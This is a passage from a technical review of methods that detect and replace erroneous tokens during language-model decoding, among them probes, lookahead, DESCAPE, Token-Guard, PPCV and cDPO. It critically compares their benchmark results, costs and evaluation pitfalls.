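| Llama-2 7B | 31.9 to 48.4 | 63.6 to 67.7 | 59.8 to 61.8 | 29.3 to 30.7 | 32.6 to 33.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | 49.7 to 52.3 | 77.2 to 77.7 | 65.1 to 66.4 | 36.6 to 37.1 | 35.9 to 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.4 to 28.9 | 77.6 to 78.7 | 72.0 to 72.7 | 26.1 to 26.9 | 25.6 to 28.1 |

Every score rose, but only Llama-2's scores on TruthfulQA and StrategyQA rose by more than 2.6 points. On EntityQuestions, the source of the probe's training questions, the method reduced the number of errors by only 1% to 2%. Monitoring Decoding, which relies on a larger model, removed 21% to 30% of the errors on a different benchmark, TriviaQA.

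Removing the risk term from the score lowered results by at most 1.2 points on any benchmark, so the probe does little to select the replacement. It matters more for deciding when to roll back. When Guo and colleagues instead triggered rollbacks wherever the second most probable token had at least 70% of the probability of the first, the results were mostly no better than greedy decoding, and with Llama-2 they were worse on all five benchmarks. This trigger also misses errors where the model gives the wrong token a much higher probability than any other.

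### Looking ahead before choosing a token

The activations can also help before a token is added to the answer. In *HALLUCANA* (Li, Dayanik and colleagues, 2024), one classifier uses the activations at the end of the prompt to estimate how likely the model is to answer truthfully. If the estimate is too low, the model declines to answer.

If the model does answer, a second classifier helps choose tokens, but only where entropy is high. In the researchers' example, "King Charles was born in the Buckingham Palace", entropy is low at "Palace" because "Buckingham" almost determines it. Entropy is higher at "Buckingham", where other continuations are still plausible.

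At such a point, the system takes the three most probable tokens and continues each one for up to eight tokens, which is usually enough to complete the claim. The classifier estimates the truthfulness $c$ of each continuation from the activations at its end. The system discards any token whose $c$ is below a threshold. It multiplies the model's own score for each remaining token by $c^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ sets the classifier's influence, and picks the token with the highest result. If it discards all three, it writes a full stop.

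Li and colleagues trained both classifiers on short trivia questions and tested them on a different task, biographies of 500 people by Falcon-7B-Instruct.

| Method | Facts supported | Facts per biography | Prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 25.4% | 15.2 | 100% |
| Beam search | 29.9% | 11.7 | 94.2% |
| Check before writing | 30.3% | 15.1 | 71.7% |
| Lookahead | 30.9% | 14.0 | 75.4% |
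| Check and lookahead | 36.0% | 14.4 | 56.3% |

Much of the improvement comes from answering fewer prompts. Multiplying the averages gives a rough count of facts per prompt. With both parts of the method, false facts fell from about 11.3 to 5.2, but supported facts also fell, from about 3.9 to 2.9. The lookahead alone left about 7.3 false and 3.3 supported facts, while beam search, a standard method that doesn't use the classifier, left about 7.7 and 3.3. The classifier therefore had little advantage over beam search for choosing tokens.

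On a separate set of 183 people, discarding tokens as well as adjusting their scores raised the share of supported facts from 25.3% to 33.7%. A modest score adjustment can't overcome a large difference in probability, and it doesn't help when all three candidates are false.

Restricting the lookahead to uncertain points also mattered. When Li and colleagues ran it at every token, the model answered only 16.4% of prompts instead of 48.6%, because false alarms accumulated. With this restriction, however, the lookahead never examines a token like "24", which the model writes with low entropy.

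### Measuring what certain layers contribute

DESCAPE, the method in *Look Before You Leap*, uses a signal that can be high even when entropy is low. Each transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and earlier research traced much of a model's factual recall to the feed-forward parts of the middle layers. The researchers switched off the feed-forward parts of seven neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much less probable the right answer became. The probability fell most when they did this to layers 12 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and layers 20 to 26 in Mistral-7B.

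The signal for a candidate token $v$ is the difference these layers make to its log-probability:

$$\delta(v) = \log p(v) - \log p_{\text{off}}(v)$$

Here $p_{\text{off}}$ is the token's probability with the chosen parts switched off. A value of 3 means the layers make the token about 20 times as probable. The signal is near zero for words such as "the" and high for names and numbers. In wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, very high values were more common at false tokens than at others.

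Computing $\delta$ directly requires running the model twice, so the researchers trained a small network to estimate it from the activations and the candidate token. DESCAPE adds the estimate to an ordinary beam search:

$$\text{score}(v) = \log p(v) - 0.5\max(0, \delta(v) - 3) + b(v)$$

The bonus $b(v)$ is 0.3 if $\delta(v)$ is at least 0.5 and below 3, and zero otherwise. A moderate signal therefore counts in a token's favour, while a very high one counts against it. The system adjusts the score before choosing the token, so there is no rollback.

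In the Mars example, suppose "Three" has a signal of 6 and "It" has a signal of 1. If their probabilities are 0.60 and 0.30, "Three" scores −2.01 and "It" scores −0.90, so "It" ranks higher. If the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.01, the scores are −1.52 and −4.31, so "Three" ranks higher. The signal for "Three" would have to exceed 11.6 to change that ranking. DESCAPE can therefore detect a confident error but fail to replace it.

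The results for Llama-3.1 are very uneven. F1 here measures how many words the answer shares with the reference.

| Measure | Greedy decoding | Beam search | DESCAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true | 62.9 | 63.6 | 62.0 |
| TruthfulQA, true × informative | 44.4 | 44.9 | 48.5 |
| FActScore | 47.1 | 44.9 | 67.2 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 10.1 | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Natural Questions, F1 | 25.2 | 24.4 | 23.4 |
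| TriviaQA, exact match | 35.7 | 53.6 | 39.8 |
| TriviaQA, F1 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.6 |

Exact match on Natural Questions fell partly because Llama-3.1's answers were longer with DESCAPE. They averaged 44 tokens instead of 12, and a long answer can't exactly match a short reference. The researchers therefore added a looser measure that only requires the answer to contain the reference. On this measure, greedy decoding scores 75.4% and DESCAPE scores 75.8%.

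The published columns for the two benchmarks seem to be swapped, however, because several of the looser TriviaQA scores are below the exact-match scores, which shouldn't be possible. With the columns swapped back, the score on Natural Questions rises from 41.9% to 49.6%. Accuracy doesn't fall under either reading, but a longer answer has more chances to contain the right words. Asking for only a name or short phrase raised DESCAPE's exact match by 13 points, though the researchers don't show how much the same instruction would help greedy decoding.

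The gain in FActScore should be interpreted as cautiously as the loss in exact match. It was 20.1 points for Llama-3.1 but only 0.9 for Mistral and 0.1 for Qwen2.5. In a pilot test on 100 Llama-3.1 biographies, the same search scored 57.8 with the signal turned off and 61.6 with it on, a difference of 3.8 points, so the signal may account for only a small part of the 20.1-point gain. On TruthfulQA, the improvement for Llama-3.1 came entirely from more informative answers, since the share of true answers fell slightly.

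A badly placed threshold could explain why Llama-3.1 behaved so differently. Among its candidates with a positive signal, the median signal was 3.1, so the penalty applied to more than half of them. The median was about 1.8 for the other two models. When the correct token already ranked first in short answers, it stayed first after the penalty at 98% to nearly 100% of steps. But keeping a correct token in first place is easier than promoting one that ranks lower.

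On HotpotQA, DESCAPE corrected only slightly more answers than it spoiled. It answered 35.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 34.7% for beam search, and kept 84.6% of the answers that beam search had got right. These percentages are consistent with a set of 300 questions, in which DESCAPE would have corrected 19 answers and spoiled 16.

### Scoring tokens, segments and whole answers

Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, check the text at three levels. The first score judges each candidate token by how well it fits the preceding text and how probable it is:

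$$F(v) = 0.6\,\cos(h_v, \bar h) + 0.4\,p(v)$$

Here $h_v$ holds the activations for the candidate, and $\bar h$ is the average over the tokens accepted so far. At the first step, $\bar h$ is the average over the prompt. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The system rejects candidates that score below 0.4.

This score gives little indication of whether a token is true. "Three" and "Two" both fit a sentence about the number of moons, so suppose both have a cosine of 0.8. If their probabilities are 0.60 and 0.10, "Three" scores 0.72 and "Two" scores 0.52, so both pass and the false token, "Three", ranks higher. Any token with a cosine of at least 0.67 passes however improbable it is, and a token with a probability of 0.98 passes with almost any positive cosine.

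The second level groups accepted tokens into segments. A segment's score combines its token scores, how smoothly the activations change from one token to the next, and how well the segment matches the prompt. The system keeps segments that score at least 0.75 and discards those below 0.55. For a segment in between, it rewrites the lowest-scoring token and one token on either side, up to three times. It leaves the later segments in place, so they can still contain text that depended on the replaced token.

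At the third level, the system assembles segments into complete chains of reasoning and scores each chain for factual support and coherence. The factual score includes a comparison with relevant sources, so the method doesn't rely only on the model's own signals. The system revises any chain with a combined score below 0.7 and responds "cannot answer" if no chain passes after two rounds.

Zhu and colleagues tested Token-Guard on seven sets of questions. Most of the sets come with a text that contains the answer, so they test careful reading more than recall. In one passage about an American football match, Frank Gore ran 148 yards in the first half and scored on a 61-yard run. When asked how many yards Gore scored, two competing methods answered 148, while Token-Guard gave the correct answer, 61.

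Token-Guard raised the average F1 from 28.3 to 51.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 44.3 to 54.0 for Qwen3-8B. The best competing methods in the main comparison reached 34.7 and 45.8. In an additional test with Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RAG, which trains a model to retrieve and judge documents, scored slightly higher than Token-Guard, at 51.8.

Part of Token-Guard's gain comes from its prompts, which specify the form of the answer for each dataset. This affects F1, a score based on shared words. Without these prompts, F1 on the history passages fell from 68.5 to 55.2, about the same as the best competitor's 56.0. Removing the token score lowered F1 more, to 47.5. The token score favours tokens close to the prompt, which presumably helps when the prompt contains the answer, but it has no such advantage when the model must recall a fact.

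In the one test without a supplied text, StrategyQA, accuracy rose from 62.3% to 69.4% with LLaMA-7B, an early model. But on RAGTruth, which has long source texts, Token-Guard with a 3-billion-parameter Llama had an F1 of 15.7, compared with 32.7 for simply asking the model to reason step by step. With Llama-3.1-8B, Token-Guard took an average of 113 seconds per question on four of the datasets, about 12 times as long as step-by-step reasoning.

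### Rereading the answer under reworded questions

Rewording the question requires access to token probabilities but not to activations or a trained probe. *Finding the Cracks* calls its version of this method PPCV, short for Paraphrastic Probing and Consistency Verification. It works on a finished answer:

1. The model answers the question with greedy decoding.
2. The same model writes four rewordings of the question, or three for multiple-choice science questions.
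3. The system places the original answer after each reworded question. The model reads it once and gives its probabilities at every position, without writing anything new.
4. The system marks each position where the model's top choice is no longer the token in the answer.
5. It selects the marked position with the largest gap between the two probabilities.
6. It cuts the answer there and tries ten tokens, including the original one.
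7. From each of these tokens, the model completes the answer under the original question and under every rewording.
8. The system keeps the token whose final answer under the original question agrees with the most rewordings.

The gap in the fifth step is

$$\Delta = \max_w p(w) - p(\text{written token})$$

where both probabilities come from the reworded question. If the model now gives "Two" 0.7 and the written token "Three" 0.2, the gap is 0.5. The system uses the largest gap that any rewording produces. If two answers agree with equally many rewordings, it gives more weight to the rewordings that differ most from the original question.

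In one solution, this procedure marked the token "subtracting" in a faulty reasoning step. Replacing it with "winning" led the model to correct the later steps and reach the right answer.

In another example of such a change, the researchers used rollouts instead of rewording to find the token. The problem asked how many children were at a basketball match with 10,000 spectators, of whom 7,000 were men, if there were five times as many children as women. The model started to calculate the number of "women", treated all 3,000 remaining spectators as women and got 15,000 children. When "remaining" replaced "women", the model split the 3,000 into women and children and correctly answered 2,500.

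The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in percent. GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, SVAMP contains simple arithmetic problems, and ARC contains multiple-choice science questions. Self-consistency samples complete answers and chooses the most common result.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | MATH500 | SVAMP | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 77.4 | 28.0 | 31.0 | 83.0 | 58.9 |
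| Self-consistency, 48 answers | 80.6 | 31.8 | 37.8 | 85.1 | 60.8 |
| Vote among answers to reworded questions | 83.6 | 33.2 | 40.6 | 87.7 | 61.6 |
| PPCV at random positions | 82.1 | 40.3 | 42.1 | 84.8 | 75.7 |
| PPCV with a simple vote at the end | 87.2 | 47.4 | 48.2 | 88.8 | 86.2 |
| Full PPCV | 88.2 | 49.7 | 50.0 | 89.6 | 88.3 |

PPCV beat self-consistency on all five benchmarks, by 4.5 to 27.6 points, while generating a similar number of outputs. Trying ten tokens under five versions of a question requires 50 continuations, compared with 48 complete answers for self-consistency, though each continuation starts partway through an answer.

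Random positions, the more informative control, produced 27% to 59% of the full gain, depending on the benchmark, so much of the improvement comes from branching and comparing the results. Choosing the position by rewording adds the remaining 5 to 13 points. The final check against the rewordings adds only 0.8 to 2.4 points over a simple vote.

The large gain on ARC, the benchmark closest to factual recall, is less impressive because four other search methods reached between 81% and 85% without looking for a critical token. The low score for single answers may therefore reflect poorly formatted or incomplete answers as well as wrong facts.

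The advantage also depends on the model. With Mistral-7B, PPCV scored 14.6% on MATH500, compared with 14.2% for self-consistency. With the much larger Qwen3-32B, PPCV raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 40%, or three more problems out of 30.

Rewording can introduce errors. The prompt that asks for rewordings includes a problem about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, a total of three. Three of the five sample rewordings of this problem change the amount of white fibre and therefore the answer. One says the robe takes one and a half times as much white as blue, which makes the total five. A wrong rewording could make a correct token look suspect or count against the right answer in the final check.

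For factual questions, the main weakness is that a model can give the same false answer however the question is worded. If it always says that Mars has three moons, no token stands out, and the false answer gets the highest possible agreement. Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is correct. In a test on GSM8K, over 90% of correct continuations agreed with at least one rewording, compared with about 30% of wrong ones.

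### Whether a model can correct its own errors

All these methods face the same objection. A model uses the same parameters to write, check and replace a token, so if it has learned something false, its check is likely to miss the error. *Look Before You Leap* raises this objection against earlier methods in which a model verifies its own answers.

Results from Self-Refine, which prompts a model to criticise its answer and then rewrite it, give the objection some support. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Self-Refine lowered Llama-3's accuracy on StrategyQA from 77.2% to 69.3%, although it raised Llama-2's from 63.6% to 66.2%. In the DESCAPE experiments, it lowered Qwen2.5's F1 on TriviaQA from 56.0 to 47.3.

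There is good evidence against the objection's assumption that the model's output reflects everything it has stored. The classifier that Li and colleagues used during generation scored 37.5 at finding unreliable sentences, on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 100. A measure based on output probabilities scored 10.4. Similarly, Guo and colleagues' rollbacks helped when a probe triggered them but mostly failed when output probabilities did.

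An answer is also easier to judge once the model has written it. On SciQ, a probe that read the activations before the model answered predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.65, and one that also had the answer reached 0.87. On TriviaQA, the figures were 0.68 and 0.76. A model's activations can therefore reveal an error a few tokens after the model makes it, which is a reason to use rollback.

But a probe learns from labels that compare answers with known facts, so using one isn't purely self-correction. The probe may also learn something simpler than truth. Li and colleagues trained one classifier only on how often the names in a question and its answer appeared together in the model's training text, without telling it which answers were correct. Before generation, it predicted errors slightly better than a classifier trained on correctness, scoring 48.1 against 44.2. For individual sentences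 it did worse, scoring 23.1 against 37.5.

Familiarity is therefore more useful for deciding whether to answer than for deciding whether a particular claim is true. It would be especially misleading for a popular misconception, which may appear in the training text more often than the correction. Li and colleagues also cite research showing that probes for truth can fail after small changes in the data and that the signal differs between tasks.

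Even a reliable warning of an error doesn't identify the right token. Ruscio and Thompson found that errors are no easier to repair when the activations contain traces of the right answer. Dynamic Self-Verify Decoding chooses the replacement only from the model's five best continuations, and HALLUCANA only from its three most probable tokens. The small gains on EntityQuestions are consistent with this limit.

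The objection is therefore too strong for facts the model has stored but didn't select, and largely correct for facts it never learned or learned wrongly. DESCAPE's researchers acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish between these cases. When the fact is missing, declining to answer is safer than trying other tokens. HALLUCANA's check before writing does this with almost no extra computation, but it left 28% of the biography prompts unanswered.

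## Judging whether the intervention works and is worth its cost

An answer can improve after a replacement for reasons that have little to do with the new token. Regenerating the answer from almost any point sometimes corrects the error, and if a larger model supplies the token, that model might have answered correctly by itself. A fair test therefore compares the method with several alternatives, using the same questions, prompt and scoring for all.

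| Compare the method with | To find out whether |
|---|---|
| The untouched model | it helps at all |
| The same procedure at random tokens | the detector finds tokens that matter |
| Restarting from scratch with the same token budget | keeping the earlier text is useful |
| Choosing among complete answers at equal compute | a local search beats whole-response resampling |
| The reference model alone, if there is one | the small model is needed |

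When flagged tokens are compared with random ones, the random tokens have to resemble the flagged ones. Replacing a token near the start of an answer leaves more text to regenerate than replacing one near the end, so a detector that tends to flag early tokens could beat random positions even if its scores had nothing to do with errors. Matching each random token to a flagged one by position in the answer and kind of word removes this advantage.

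The code rollback study, *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*, shows why this control is needed. On HumanEval, the system used uncertainty to choose the line to return to 1,346 times. In 226 of these cases, the researchers could compare the choice with a line named in an error message, and 86% of the choices were within three lines of it. HumanEval programs are short, so many randomly chosen lines would be that close too. The next check passed after 78% of the uncertainty-guided rollbacks, but there is no pass rate for rollbacks to random lines to compare this with.

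All the studies in the next table compared their method with the untouched model. The table shows which other comparisons they made in their main experiments.

| Study | Random tokens or a similar control | Restart or resampling | Larger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | No | Four sampled answers, compute not matched | No |
| *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* | No | Restart with the same token budget | No larger model involved |
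| Yang and colleagues | Rollback triggered by a weaker detector | No | No larger model involved |
| *Look Before You Leap* | Same search with the signal off, 100 questions | No | No larger model involved |
| *Finding the Cracks* | Yes | 48 complete answers, roughly equal compute | No larger model involved |

*Finding the Cracks* comes closest to a full set of comparisons. In Verifier-Guided Decoding, the weaker detector made captions slightly worse, so the extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement with the full detector. Among the studies that use a larger model, the one by Shen and colleagues tested both random positions and the larger model alone.

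### Restarting with the same budget

*Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* compared rollback with restarting at an equal budget of 1,536 tokens per task, with at most 768 in one attempt. A task counted as solved only if the final program passed every hidden test. Rollback had the higher pass@1 in all 35 combinations of seven models and five benchmarks, with gains of 0.01 to 0.26. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-7B on a C++ version of HumanEval, where pass@1 was 0.17 with restarting and 0.43 with rollback. On recent competition problems from CodeForces, the gains were only 0.02 to 0.04.

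These runs used a temperature of 0, so a restart had little chance of producing a different answer. The researchers also ran a comparison at a temperature of 0.2, using CodeLlama-7B on HumanEval. The last column below divides the average number of tokens by the share of tasks solved.

| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens per task | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from scratch | 23.2% | 1,224 | 5,280 |
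| Rollback guided by error messages | 32.3% | 935 | 2,890 |
| Rollback guided by both error messages and uncertainty | 41.5% | 644 | 1,550 |

The full system used about half as many tokens as restarting. Part of the saving comes from solving more tasks, since generation stops once a program passes the example tests. The token count doesn't include the time spent running those tests after every line.

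Restarting solved no more tasks than a single greedy attempt. A temperature of 0.2 keeps the attempts similar, and the budget covers only two attempts of the maximum length. A stronger test would choose the restart temperature on separate tasks. On CodeForces, the full system solved four of 90 problems and restarting solved two, which is too few to show which is better.

Factual questions have no tests to show when to stop generating new answers. The restarted model would therefore need the same detector as the rollback method, applied to each complete answer. Otherwise the comparison would not separate the benefit of the detector from the benefit of keeping the earlier text.

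### What the methods cost

The table gives running times relative to greedy decoding. Each study used its own model, hardware and questions, so only times from the same study are directly comparable.

| Method | Time relative to greedy decoding | Study | Measured per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring Decoding | 5.70 | Chang and colleagues | token |
| Self-Refine (criticise and rewrite) | 9.15 | Chang and colleagues | token |
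| Integrative Decoding (combine samples at every token) | 9.18 | Chang and colleagues | token |
| Universal Self-Consistency (pick the most consistent answer) | 12.32 | Chang and colleagues | token |
| Fine-Grained Self-Consistency (merge what the answers share) | 15.88 | Chang and colleagues | token |
| Verifier-Guided Decoding | 1.61 | Yang and colleagues | caption |
| DESCAPE | 1.10 | *Look Before You Leap* | token |
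| DoLa | 1.11 | *Look Before You Leap* | token |
| Beam search | 1.54 | *Look Before You Leap* | token |
| Self-Refine | 7.24 | *Look Before You Leap* | token |

The slowdown from Monitoring Decoding is uncertain because its two published speed figures disagree. Chang and colleagues report a latency of 113.78 milliseconds per token, which corresponds to about 8.8 tokens per second, but they also report a throughput of 18.99 tokens per second. The two figures match for every other method they timed. If the throughput is correct, Monitoring Decoding takes 2.7 times as long as greedy decoding, rather than the 5.7 times implied by the latency.

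The comparison with resampling is also uneven. Chang and colleagues timed the sampling methods with eight responses but measured their accuracy with four. With four, Universal Self-Consistency would take roughly 6 times as long as greedy decoding, about the same as Monitoring Decoding. They also used a batch size of one, although a system with enough memory can generate complete answers in parallel because they don't depend on each other. Monitoring Decoding has to finalize each block before it starts the next.

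The comparison favours resampling even more if we count arithmetic instead of time. The computation per token grows roughly in proportion to a model's parameters, so a 70-billion-parameter model does about ten times as much arithmetic to read a token as a 7-billion-parameter model does to write it. Monitoring Decoding saves time because the reference model can read three tokens in one pass, but this doesn't reduce the arithmetic. With equal compute, the small model could write about 11 complete answers, and this estimate leaves out the computation for the tree search.

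The larger Llama-2 also needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16 bits per parameter, but the timing test ran on a single 80-gigabyte processor. Chang and colleagues presumably compressed the model or kept part of it in slower memory, and either would affect the times.

DESCAPE's low time per token depends on stopping its search early. In a test on 100 TruthfulQA questions, turning off early stopping raised the time from 27.5 to 56.1 milliseconds per token, compared with 25.0 for greedy decoding. Time per token also doesn't account for longer answers. On Natural Questions, DESCAPE lengthened Llama-3.1's answers from 12 tokens to 44, so each answer would take about four times as long.

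Verifier-Guided Decoding took 2.73 seconds per caption at the setting that accepts 90% of true mentions, compared with 1.69 seconds for greedy decoding. The 70% setting must take longer, because the system intervened in 2,447 of the 4,500 NoCaps captions, up from 661 at the 90% setting, and made about five times as many rollbacks.

None of these times includes preparation, such as labelling data, training a probe or finding the layers that DESCAPE uses.

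Dividing the extra time by the gain in accuracy gives the extra time per additional correct answer. Monitoring Decoding raised Llama-2's accuracy on TriviaQA by 7.3 percentage points. If answers keep the same length, each additional correct answer takes as much extra time as generating about 64 ordinary answers (4.7 / 0.073). With the more favourable throughput figure, the equivalent is about 23 ordinary answers.

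### When a larger model is already running

A system that runs a larger model at every step could simply let that model write the whole answer. The larger model alone was far more accurate than the two models combined in Shen and colleagues' experiment, and slightly more accurate in Fu and colleagues' tests of R2R.

Speculative decoding makes this alternative more attractive because it produces the larger model's answers faster than that model could alone. Its rule for accepting the small model's drafts preserves the larger model's probabilities. Monitoring Decoding would be the better choice only if it were faster than speculative decoding or more accurate than its reference model, and Chang and colleagues tested neither possibility.

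The case for R2R is stronger because the large model generates only a small share of the tokens. It still has to process the rest, but it can process many of them in one pass.

### The net change in accuracy

Interventions repair some wrong answers and spoil some right ones. Let $A$ be the model's accuracy without intervention. The detector flags a share $r$ of the wrong answers, and the replacement repairs a share $c$ of those. It also flags a share $f$ of the right answers, and the replacement spoils a share $d$ of those. Wrong answers make up $1-A$ of the total, so the net change is:

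$$\Delta = (1-A)\,r\,c - A\,f\,d$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that $r = 0.6$, $c = 0.35$, $f = 0.1$ and $d = 0.3$.

| Accuracy before | Repaired, as a share of all answers | Spoiled, as a share of all answers | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10.5% | 1.5% | +9.0 points |
| 0.70 | 6.3% | 2.1% | +4.2 points |
| 0.875 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1.1% | 2.9% | −1.8 points |

The same detector and replacement method help a model that is right 70% of the time and harm one that is right 95% of the time. Setting the net change to zero gives the accuracy at which the benefit disappears:

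$$A^* = \frac{rc}{rc + fd}$$

On HotpotQA, DESCAPE apparently repaired 19 of 196 wrong answers and spoiled 16 of 104 right ones. That puts $rc$ at about 0.097 and $fd$ at about 0.154, so the break-even accuracy is 39%. The model started a little below that, so its accuracy rose slightly. At the same rates, a model that started at 50% would lose about three percentage points.

The shares $r$ and $f$ are measured over whole answers, so false alarms do more damage in long ones. If a detector has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each correct token, it will flag at least one token in 26% of correct 300-token answers. Raising $f$ from 0.10 to 0.26 in the example cuts the gain at 70% accuracy from 4.2 points to 0.9. For long answers with many facts, counting repaired and spoiled facts is better, since one answer can contain both.

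### How many questions a test needs

When both versions answer the same questions, only the answers that change matter. If a share $u$ of all answers is repaired and a share $v$ is spoiled, the standard error of the net change over $n$ questions is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{u + v - (u-v)^2}{n}}$$

For the 4.2-point gain in the example, $u$ is 0.063 and $v$ is 0.021. With HumanEval's 164 tasks, the standard error would be 2.2 points, so the gain would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 370 questions if both versions answer the same ones, or about 1,800 per version if each answers a different set.

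Yang and colleagues used a paired test of this kind on NoCaps. The 4,500 images were enough to show that even a one-point fall in the share of captions with a false object was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 6.1 × 10⁻⁹).

Smaller tests can mislead. In *Look Before You Leap*, two runs of the same DESCAPE configuration, each on 100 TruthfulQA questions, scored 52.8 and 48.2. The search scored 43.6 with the signal off, so the signal appeared to add 9.2 points in one run and 4.6 in the other.

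### Problems with scoring

Chang and colleagues scored TriviaQA and NQ-Open by checking whether an accepted answer appeared anywhere in the response. This rule would count "Mars has three moons, although some people say two" as correct. Longer responses are also more likely to contain an accepted answer, so a method can appear to improve accuracy just by making responses longer.

Exact match has the opposite weakness, since it penalises long answers. In *Look Before You Leap*, asking for only a name or short phrase raised DESCAPE's exact-match scores by 5.5 to 21 points across three models and two benchmarks. Most reported gains in this field are smaller than that, so all methods in a comparison need the same instruction about answer length.

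A language model can judge meaning instead, but the result depends on what it is asked. For TruthfulQA, Chang and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each answer was closer in meaning to a list of correct answers or a list of incorrect ones. A vague or partly false answer can pass this test because it only has to be closer to the correct list. Llama-3.1-70B scored very differently in Yeom and colleagues' experiments than in Sok and colleagues', which suggests that the choice between matching and judging may also change the results greatly.

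Only repaired or spoiled answers affect the result, so people can check just those. In the example with 70% accuracy, a test of 400 questions would produce about 34 of them, few enough to read by hand.

Another problem arises when researchers train a detector with the same labels they use for scoring. Yang and colleagues did this with CHAIR. The share of false objects fell by 37% on CHAIR's own benchmark, but by 11% on NoCaps, where they scored captions against separately verified image labels. The shorter NoCaps captions may explain part of the difference, but the detector may also have learned patterns specific to the labelling program.

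A method can also lower its error rate by saying less. On NoCaps, a competing method, OWL, mentioned objects known to be absent in 7.5% of captions, slightly fewer than Verifier-Guided Decoding's 7.9%. But it also shortened the average caption from 12.4 to 8.0 words and returned 174 empty ones. A test should therefore report coverage or the number of correct facts alongside the error rate, and count refusals separately from correct answers.

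### Weak baselines and old models

A new method can beat every competitor in a table without improving much on ordinary decoding, because the competitors may score below ordinary decoding themselves. DoLa, a common competitor, often does. In Chang and colleagues' results, it scored below greedy decoding in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, counting only truthfulness on TruthfulQA. On GSM8K, it lost 7.7 to 12.2 points. In *Look Before You Leap*, it scored below greedy decoding in 13 of 15 combinations, counting one main measure per benchmark. Qwen2.5's FActScore, for example, fell from 40.7 to 28.6.

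These losses may mean that DoLa doesn't work well on these models, or that the researchers used unsuitable settings. Chang and colleagues used the upper layers for every benchmark, including arithmetic. A fairer comparison would tune each competing method on separate questions, with as much effort as the new one received.

Greedy decoding is the safer baseline, but the reported differences are worth recalculating. Chang and colleagues' table lists a 5.5-point gain for Integrative Decoding on TriviaQA with Llama-2, but the score fell from 64.8 with greedy decoding to 59.3, a loss of 5.5 points.

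The tested models are small and old by the standards of December 2026. The tests of Monitoring Decoding, Verifier-Guided Decoding and DESCAPE modified the output of models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024. The largest model in the code study was the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama, from 2023. The results don't establish the values of $r$, $c$, $f$ and $d$ for a current frontier model.

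A stronger model may still make enough errors to be worth correcting, because $A$ is its accuracy on the questions where the system intervenes. Even the best model is far from perfect on Artificial Analysis's hard factual test. On easy questions, the same model may be right nearly every time, in which case the formula implies that its answers are better left alone. A system could intervene only on the kinds of question where a test has shown a net gain.

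### Training on the located tokens

Someone who can change a model's parameters can instead use the located tokens as training data. After training, the model generates answers at its normal speed.

Both methods extend direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In mathematics, the two answers often share most of their wording, so making the wrong answer less likely can also make good steps less likely. Lin and colleagues designed cDPO to concentrate the penalty on critical tokens.

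To avoid running rollouts for every token, they fine-tune one copy of the model on correct solutions and another on wrong ones. They then compare the probabilities that the two copies give each token of a wrong solution:

$$s_t = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{P_{\text{correct}}(y_t)^{2}}{P_{\text{wrong}}(y_t)}$$

This is the formula at the setting used in the paper, and $Z$ makes the scores at each position add up to 1. During training, each token of the wrong solution gets a weight of $1 - s_t$. Suppose the copy trained on correct solutions gives "owed" a probability of 0.05 and "paid" 0.60, while the other copy gives them 0.60 and 0.10. If one other token has all the remaining probability in each copy, "owed" scores 0.001 and "paid" scores 0.90. Their weights are then 0.999 and 0.10, so training penalises "owed" about ten times as heavily.

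The table shows accuracy averaged over three models, which are the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3 and a 7-billion-parameter math model from DeepSeek. RPO is DPO with an added term that keeps correct answers probable, without locating any tokens.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 30.1% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 70.1% | 30.9% |
| DPO from the base model | 70.5% | 29.4% |
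| RPO | 75.4% | 32.3% |
| cDPO | 77.2% | 33.4% |

RPO achieves most of the improvement, and cDPO adds only 1.8 and 1.1 points. Some of that gain may not come from the critical tokens, because Lin and colleagues doubled the learning rate for cDPO to compensate for its smaller weights. With the DeepSeek model on MATH500, cDPO solved only one more problem than RPO.

They estimate that their way of finding tokens takes 0.002% of the computation of rollouts, but they count processing a whole solution as equal to generating one token. Their rollout figures imply solutions of about 135 tokens, so counting tokens for both methods gives about 0.3%. Including the 64 solutions they sampled for each problem raises it to nearly 2%, which is still far less computation than rollouts take.

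Ko and colleagues train on even less of the text. Their method, Cliff-DPO, applies DPO at a single position, treating the cliff token as the worse choice and a token that keeps the success probability up as the better one. They used rollouts on the GSM8K training problems to find these positions. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | GSM8K | GSM1K | MATH500 | Token positions trained on |
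|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2% | 78.2% | 48.1% | None |
| DPO | 83.2% | 78.4% | 47.6% | 1,952,191 |
| cDPO | 84.7% | 81.7% | 49.1% | 3,232,251 |
| Cliff-DPO, deterministic cliffs | 82.1% | 78.1% | 48.5% | 5,618 |
| Cliff-DPO, uncertain cliffs | 84.6% | 79.6% | 50.8% | 20,848 |
| Cliff-DPO, sampled-off cliffs | 83.1% | 78.3% | 49.1% | 13,236 |

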